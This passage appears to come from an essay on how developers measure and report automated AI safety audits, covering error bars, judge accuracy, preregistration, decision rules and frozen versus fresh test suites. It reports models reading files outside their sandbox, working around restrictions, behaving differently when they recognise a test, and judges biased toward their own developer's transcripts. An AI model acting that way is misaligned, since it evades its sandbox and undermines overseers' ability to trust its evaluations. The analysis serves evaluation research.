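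Readers of a safety report need enough detail to do this kind of check themselves. Otherwise they have to trust the developer's interpretation of its own test results, and the developer usually wants to release the model.

### What developers publish now

Developers often release a model with a system card, a report on its abilities and safety tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, one model with two sets of safeguards, describes an automated audit much like Petri's. Anthropic started from about 2,100 scenario descriptions, most of them handwritten. An auditor turned each description into a session with the target, and a judge scored the transcript on several dozen dimensions.

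| | Petri 2.0, January 2026 | Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors | Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 | Claude Mythos 5 and a version of it without safeguards |
| Judges | Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 | Claude Mythos 5 |
| Scenario descriptions | 181 | About 2,100 |
| Transcripts per target | 362 | About 4,100 |
| Error bars | 95%, no method given | 95%, no method given |

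Anthropic names the models that ran the audit, gives the number of sessions and lists seven likely blind spots, including very long tasks, groups of agents and languages other than English. It also acknowledges that outside evaluators caught some recent incidents that its own tests had missed. For example, a partner found that in one of thousands of trials, Fable 5.1 had read files outside its sandbox (the sealed-off computer it was supposed to stay in).

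The newer audit has more than ten times as many scenarios as Petri 2.0 but less variety among the models that ran it. Two versions of Mythos 5 played the users, and Mythos 5 graded the transcripts. The scores don't show how much the habits of Mythos 5 affected them.

The choice of judge may matter more in the next audit. Anthropic tests whether its models grade a transcript more leniently when told that Claude wrote it. Mythos 5.1 was slightly more lenient, the first model to show this bias since Claude Opus 4.7. An evaluator who uses Mythos 5.1 as the next judge would therefore need to compare the scores it gives with those given by another company's model.

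The card charts 60 measures, so even two identical models would probably show a statistically significant difference on about three of them at the usual 5% level. A reader should therefore give more weight to the overall score for misaligned behaviour than to whichever narrower measure differed most. Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Claude Opus 5 on that overall score.

Scores from different system cards aren't comparable. Anthropic says that absolute scores on some dimensions reflect the mix of scenarios, and the list of scenarios changes between versions of the audit. *Automated Behavioral Audit* describes an earlier version, with 2,300 sessions from about 1,150 scenarios. Within a card, Anthropic avoids this problem by running older models on the new list of scenarios.

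### What the error bars may leave out

Anthropic collected 1,086 scores per target for Petri 2.0, six for each scenario, and scores for the same scenario tend to be alike. A 95% interval that treats all 1,086 as independent would therefore be too narrow.

Suppose 40% of the variance in single scores comes from differences between scenarios, 30% from differences between transcripts of the same scenario, and 30% from the judges. Taking the total variance as 1, the variance of the average is

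0.4/181 + 0.3/362 + 0.3/1,086 = 0.0033.

Treating the scores as independent gives 1/1,086, or 0.0009. The correct interval is therefore about 1.9 times as wide. If the six scores for a scenario always agreed, the correct interval would be about 2.4 (√6) times as wide. The September audit has about two sessions per scenario, so the same mistake would matter less there, and the correct intervals would be at most about 1.4 times as wide. Anthropic may have calculated both sets of intervals correctly, but readers can't check without knowing the method.

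The method also determines which results count as noise. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports election integrity scores that are slightly lower than Claude Opus 5's but "within the margin of error". This doesn't show that the two models are equally good, because a small test has a wide margin and a real decline can easily fall inside it. Stating the largest decline that the data can't rule out would be more useful.

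Before publishing the September card, Anthropic had Mythos 5 compare a draft of the alignment section with internal discussions. Mythos 5's review described the draft as accurate but noted that it omitted a borderline audit result on a sensitive subject. Anthropic left the result out, replying that it was within noise. It may well have been, but a table of every measure with its interval would have let readers judge for themselves. The review was also not very independent, since Mythos 5 had been an auditor and the judge in the same assessment.

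### How a score reaches the release decision

The audit section of the September card doesn't give a score that would have stopped the release. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, uses the alignment assessment to support the claim that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely, which is one part of a longer argument. The report also bases that claim on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, and an analysis of how Anthropic trained the models.

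Weighing several kinds of evidence is reasonable when no single test is good enough to decide alone. In the September card, for example, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because of incidents during cybersecurity tests, although the new model had a better audit score than Mythos 5. But without a stated limit, an outsider can't tell which result would have changed the decision. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) makes this complaint about the biology tests for Claude Mythos 5.2, a later model. Mowshowitz agrees that the model didn't reach the higher risk threshold, but wants to know what number would have put it there.

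Even a score limit may not settle the question. Anthropic tested how well a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards could run a covert influence campaign. The score fell in the range associated with a higher risk tier, but Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test appeared to have reached its ceiling and used simulated targets instead of people. Both are good reasons to doubt the test, but at least the second would apply just as much to a reassuring score, so Anthropic could have said before the run what the test was able to show.

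### What official guidance covers

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces NIST AI 800-2, a set of voluntary practices. NIST released it as an initial public draft in January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. An international guide from July still links to that draft. It covers automated benchmarks, and NIST expects to write separate guidelines for other kinds of evaluation. (NIST AI 800-3, the statistical framework described earlier, is a different publication.)

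Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) discusses the draft's advice on reporting. The draft recommends that evaluators consider publishing results for each item as well as the average, and it lists releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. It names the model's sampled answers and the choice of test items as two sources of random variation. A test generated on the fly adds variation from the generator, the simulated user and often a model judge.

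The Princeton researchers want evaluators to report how much each task's result varies between runs. In their study of 14 models, they ran every task five times. An agent that always fails the same tasks is easier to fix than one that fails different tasks each time, even if both have the same average score. The researchers also want reports to show how severe the failures were, because an average score counts a badly formatted answer the same as a deleted database.

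The July guide is *Best Practice*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include government bodies from nine countries and the European Union. It recommends that evaluators define what they are measuring, check automated grading against human judgments on a representative sample, and record every change to a test and its reason and effect. A developer using Bloom could follow all of this advice, but the guide excludes tests that evaluators build themselves, tests of how a model tends to behave, red teaming, and the interpretation of results, so it leaves out most of what this developer needs.

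The guide also notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity (whether results carry over to real conditions) and reproducibility. From 2028, Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, a first for a US state according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

Existing reports fall far short of what a deployment decision needs. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) used a review of 52 papers to build a common format for evaluation results, then applied it to about 102,000 published results. At least one basic setting, such as the temperature or the prompt template, was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported results. When several organisations had reported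 the same measure, their results differed by more than the project's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases.

These are mostly ordinary benchmarks, which have far fewer settings than a test with a generator, a simulated user and a judge. Reuel and colleagues also made every field optional, because earlier checklists took so much work that few people used them. Optional fields make sense for a catalogue of all published results, but a developer who cites a score to justify releasing a model should have to meet a higher standard.

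### A minimum report

A report on a generated safety test needs at least ten entries, each of which exposes a different error:

| Entry | What to publish | Error it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Estimand | The behaviour, the system under test, and the population of scenarios or users | A result for one population presented as a result for another |
| Seed configuration and versions | All instructions, examples, model versions, turn limits and reasoning settings | A change in the test mistaken for a change in the target |
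| Numbers at every level | Generators, base scenarios, variants, rollouts, and scorings per rollout | Near-copies or reruns counted as independent evidence |
| Variance components | The variance from each source, and the method behind the interval | An interval that covers only some of the noise |
| Judge accuracy | Sensitivity and specificity against human labels of this target's transcripts | Systematic grading mistakes |
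| Attempt budget | Attempts per request, use of rewinding, and the stopping rule | A higher rate that only reflects more tries |
| Discarded items | The number, the reasons, and the score with them included | Items removed because of how the target behaved |
| All runs | Every run on the target, including pilots and abandoned runs | A favourable run chosen from several |
| Saved suite | Scenarios, transcripts and verdicts | Faults that only a person reading the items would notice |
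| Outside rerun | Results from another organisation | Mistakes specific to one team's set-up |

The report must specify the whole system under test in its estimand. Customers of Fable 5.1 get the model together with safety filters that can hand a conversation to an older model. Anthropic ran its main audit on the model alone and a smaller audit, of about 720 sessions per model, with the filters on. Fable 5.1 scored slightly worse with its filters than without them, because the older models answered some requests that the new one would have refused. A limit on what customers receive should therefore apply to the complete system.

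The "claim contract" in *When No Benchmark Exists* fixes the scenarios, grading rules, auditor, judge, sampling settings and number of reruns. It treats any change to these as a new instrument whose scores can't be compared with the old ones. This prevents unfair comparisons but limits the claim to one auditor and one judge. According to the paper, the contract doesn't support certifying a model for deployment. A developer who wants to make a broader claim has to vary the configuration and measure the effect.

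The same paper reports the share of critical failures separately from the average score, since a high average can hide a few severe failures. It also shows why overall agreement is a poor way to choose a judge. When GPT-5 rated a failure as high or critical, the smallest local judge called it low or passed it 44% of the time. The two best local judges did so about 10% of the time, and GPT-5 did so 4% of the time when it graded again. GPT-5's verdicts can be wrong, so an evaluator should calculate the same rates with human labels.

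Publishing the saved suite makes it easier for others to find faults, but the next model may then be trained on it. If the developer wants to reuse the suite, an outside auditor can hold the full files while the developer publishes a random sample. The scenarios, settings, raw outputs and analysis scripts for SimpleAudit, the tool behind *When No Benchmark Exists*, are all public, which makes sense for a demonstration but would spoil a private test.

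An outside organisation can grade the saved transcripts again to check the judge, run the saved scenarios again to check the conversations, or generate a new suite to check whether the result depends on the particular items drawn. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* assesses how transparent and verifiable the card is, and compares it with cards from OpenAI and Google. A review of documents alone can find missing information, but it can't show whether another team would get the same score.

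Two correct runs can also give different scores. If each run uses 100 new scenarios from the same generator, the difference between two scores near 6% has a standard error of about 3.4 percentage points, so an outside team could get 10% where the developer got 6% without either having made a mistake. The report should state in advance how large a difference would count as a failed replication.

### Revising a test until it gives the expected result

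Every team revises its tests, because simulated tools break and auditors drift off topic. But people tend to look hardest for faults when a result surprises them. If a team expects its new model to be safe and the score is 14%, someone will read the transcripts and find unrealistic scenarios to remove, whereas perhaps nobody will read them if the score is 6%. Each removal may be justified, but the published scores will still be too low on average.

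Rerunning the test and keeping the best result has a similar effect. If the team generates five suites of 100 scenarios and reports the lowest score, a model with a true rate of 10% has nearly an even chance of scoring 6% or less, compared with about 12% for a single suite.

Selection can also happen while authors write the scenarios. In its advice for Petri 2.0, Anthropic suggests trying draft instructions on older models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which misbehave more readily, to see whether a scenario can bring out the behaviour. This is a sensible way to avoid useless scenarios, but if authors keep the scenarios that Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed, that model will look worse than an equally unsafe model not used for selection, and newer models will seem to have improved more than they have.

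The remedy is to separate development from measurement. The team revises the test on a pilot suite as often as it likes, keeping a log as the international guide recommends. It then writes down its planned analysis, generates a new suite from the final configuration, and runs the target on it once. Medical researchers use the term "preregistration" for publishing such a plan in advance. Reuel and colleagues include preregistration in their framework but leave the plans to separate registries, because a results page doesn't normally record what was planned.

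For a generated test, the plan should specify the main measure, the generators and judge, the number of scenarios, the rules for discarding items, the limit, and the action that follows from each possible result. It should also specify how the team will handle failures during the test. If the provider of one generator blocks a tenth of its requests, for example, a team without such a rule could choose whichever replacement gives the better score.

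A public plan might reveal too much about the test. The developer can instead publish a cryptographic hash of the plan, a short code that anyone with the file can calculate and that changes if the file does. After the release, the developer publishes the plan so readers can check that it matches the code.

Preregistration doesn't stop a team from running the test secretly beforehand and registering the plan that worked. An outside auditor could prevent this by generating the final suite. The team can still report an unplanned finding, as long as it labels the finding as exploratory and tests it again on new scenarios.

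### A decision rule, and the 6% score

The developer with the 10% limit can now decide before the test how it will use the result. The model meets the limit if the whole 95% interval is below 10%, and exceeds it if the whole interval is above 10%. If the interval includes 10%, the result is inconclusive, and the developer should treat the model as not having passed. Otherwise, a developer could always get an acceptable result by running a test too small to show anything.

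Under this rule, a model with a true rate of exactly 10% would pass about 2.5% of the time. A developer could choose a less strict rule, such as a one-sided bound that lets that model pass 5% of the time, but should choose it before seeing the data.

The model did not pass on the original suite, where its upper bound was 12.5%. With four generators and 100 scenarios from each, the upper bound would be 9.7% and the model would pass, but only if the team already knew how much generators differ.

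Adding generators makes the average more precise and improves the estimate of how much generators differ. The table is based on the variance components from the earlier pilot and one rollout per scenario. The last column gives the approximate chance that a model with a true rate of 6% would pass.

| Design | Rollouts | Upper bound if the score is 6% | Chance that a 6% model passes |
|---|---|---|---|
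| 4 generators, 100 scenarios each | 400 | 12.1% | 30% |
| 8 generators, 50 scenarios each | 400 | 9.8% | 60% |
| 8 generators, 100 scenarios each | 800 | 9.2% | 70% |
| 12 generators, 100 scenarios each | 1,200 | 8.4% | 90% |

Dividing the same 400 rollouts among eight generators instead of four roughly doubles the chance that this acceptable model passes. The last column also shows that, under a strict rule, the developer would hold back a model with a true rate of 6% about three times in ten, even with 800 rollouts.

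Suppose the team planned to start with four generators and add four more if the result was unclear, and the score is 6% both times. Checking twice gives the team two chances to pass a bad model by luck. The simplest correction divides the allowed error equally between the two checks. This raises the final upper bound from 9.2% to 9.8%, and the model still narrowly passes.

The judge's mistakes could reverse this result. If human labels show that the judge catches 80% of real failures and raises no false alarms, the upper bound becomes 9.8%/0.8, or 12.3%, and the model doesn't pass. If the judge catches 95% of failures but wrongly flags 2% of clean transcripts, the correction lowers the bound to about 8.4%. Neither figure includes the uncertainty in the judge's error rates, which would widen the interval further.

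If the labels support the second set of error rates and that uncertainty is small, the developer could report: "The judge found the behaviour in 48 of 800 rollouts, from eight generators with 100 scenarios each. After correction for judge errors and two planned checks, the upper bound is below our limit of 10%." This statement covers scenarios from comparable generators and doesn't estimate how often customers will see the behaviour.

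A developer without access to eight suitable generators can make a narrower claim. If the limit applies only to scenarios from four named generators, the differences between generators no longer count as error, and the same 400 rollouts give an upper bound of 8.3% before any correction for the judge. This claim is easier to support but less useful, because scenarios from a fifth generator might expose a weakness that those from the four did not.

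### Using a frozen suite and a fresh one together

A fixed test suite may leak into training data, and a developer who tests every version of a model on it may gradually tune the model to pass. A newly generated suite avoids both problems, but it may happen to be harder or easier than the last one.

Running both suites on both the old model and the new one helps tell these problems apart. These results are hypothetical:

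| Model | Failure rate on the frozen suite | Failure rate on the fresh suite |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 20% | 22% |
| New model | 6% | 15% |

The old model's results suggest that the fresh suite is about 2 points harder than the frozen one. The new model does 9 points worse on the fresh suite than on the frozen one, so about 7 points remain unexplained. The developer may have trained the new model on the frozen scenarios or on something very similar. The new model still looks safer than the old one, but the improvement is 7 points on the fresh suite, compared with 14 on the frozen one.

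This comparison needs large suites. With 100 scenarios in each, the standard error of the unexplained 7 points could be about 7 points, so the result would be very weak evidence. With 500, it would be about 3 points. Running both models on the same scenarios should reduce these errors somewhat. The old model must also not have seen the frozen suite in training, because that would make the fresh suite look harder than it is.

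For a release decision, the developer should compare the model's score on the fresh suite with the limit and use the frozen suite to track changes between versions. After the release, it can publish the fresh suite for inspection and write a new one for the next model. At least one generator should have downloadable weights, because providers can withdraw hosted models.

### Cost, discovery and validity

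A large developer can afford to generate the rollouts. Anthropic already runs about 4,100 sessions per model, enough to give each of eight auditors more than 500. Finding eight good auditors from different companies is harder, and a developer may not want to send conversations with an unreleased model through a competitor's servers. Auditor models with downloadable weights can run on the developer's own computers, though a weak auditor may miss failures that a strong one would find.

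Human labels probably cost more, especially for rare failures, where the evaluator needs thousands of labelled clean transcripts to estimate the judge's false-alarm rate precisely. A small organisation can't afford that for every behaviour, but it can still publish a useful, narrower claim, such as a count of failures that people confirmed in 100 named scenarios.

Some researchers use these tools only to discover problems. A report of a discovery needs the transcript, confirmation from someone who read it, and the number of times the behaviour appeared when the team repeated the scenario. It can leave out variance components. But researchers often use the same audit to measure models as well. When Anthropic says that a new model is slightly worse than Claude Opus 5 overall, it is comparing two measurements, and the reader needs to know how precise they are.

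The hardest objection to answer is that a precise score may still measure the wrong thing. A developer could fill in all ten entries and learn only how its model behaves in situations it recognises as artificial. OpenAI acknowledges in its system card for GPT-6 Astra that evaluation awareness limits what its alignment results show.

cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, examines this problem in the card for Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic used tools that read the model's internal activity to look for awareness of being tested. In 43% of audit transcripts, they linked this awareness to a choice the model made, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema found little or no estimate of whether it made the model behave better or worse.

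Suppose the developer's target also recognises 43% of its rollouts as tests. If it never misbehaves in those rollouts, a measured rate of 6% means it misbehaves in 6%/0.57, or 10.5%, of the rest, which is over the limit. If it misbehaves only when it recognises a test, its rate in the rest is zero. The developer can't find out which case is closer to the truth by running more rollouts. The report should therefore give the share of rollouts in which the target seemed aware of the test, and the failure rates with and without apparent awareness, although a difference between those rates wouldn't prove that awareness caused it.

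Monitoring real use provides a separate check. Anthropic found Fable 5.1 working around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the internal completions it examined. An audit of 4,100 sessions could easily miss something that rare unless its scenarios made the behaviour much more likely. A developer can also check whether models that score worse on a generated test cause more confirmed incidents in comparable use. Two or three models would be too few to show much, but data from a dozen releases could show whether the score predicts incidents outside the test.
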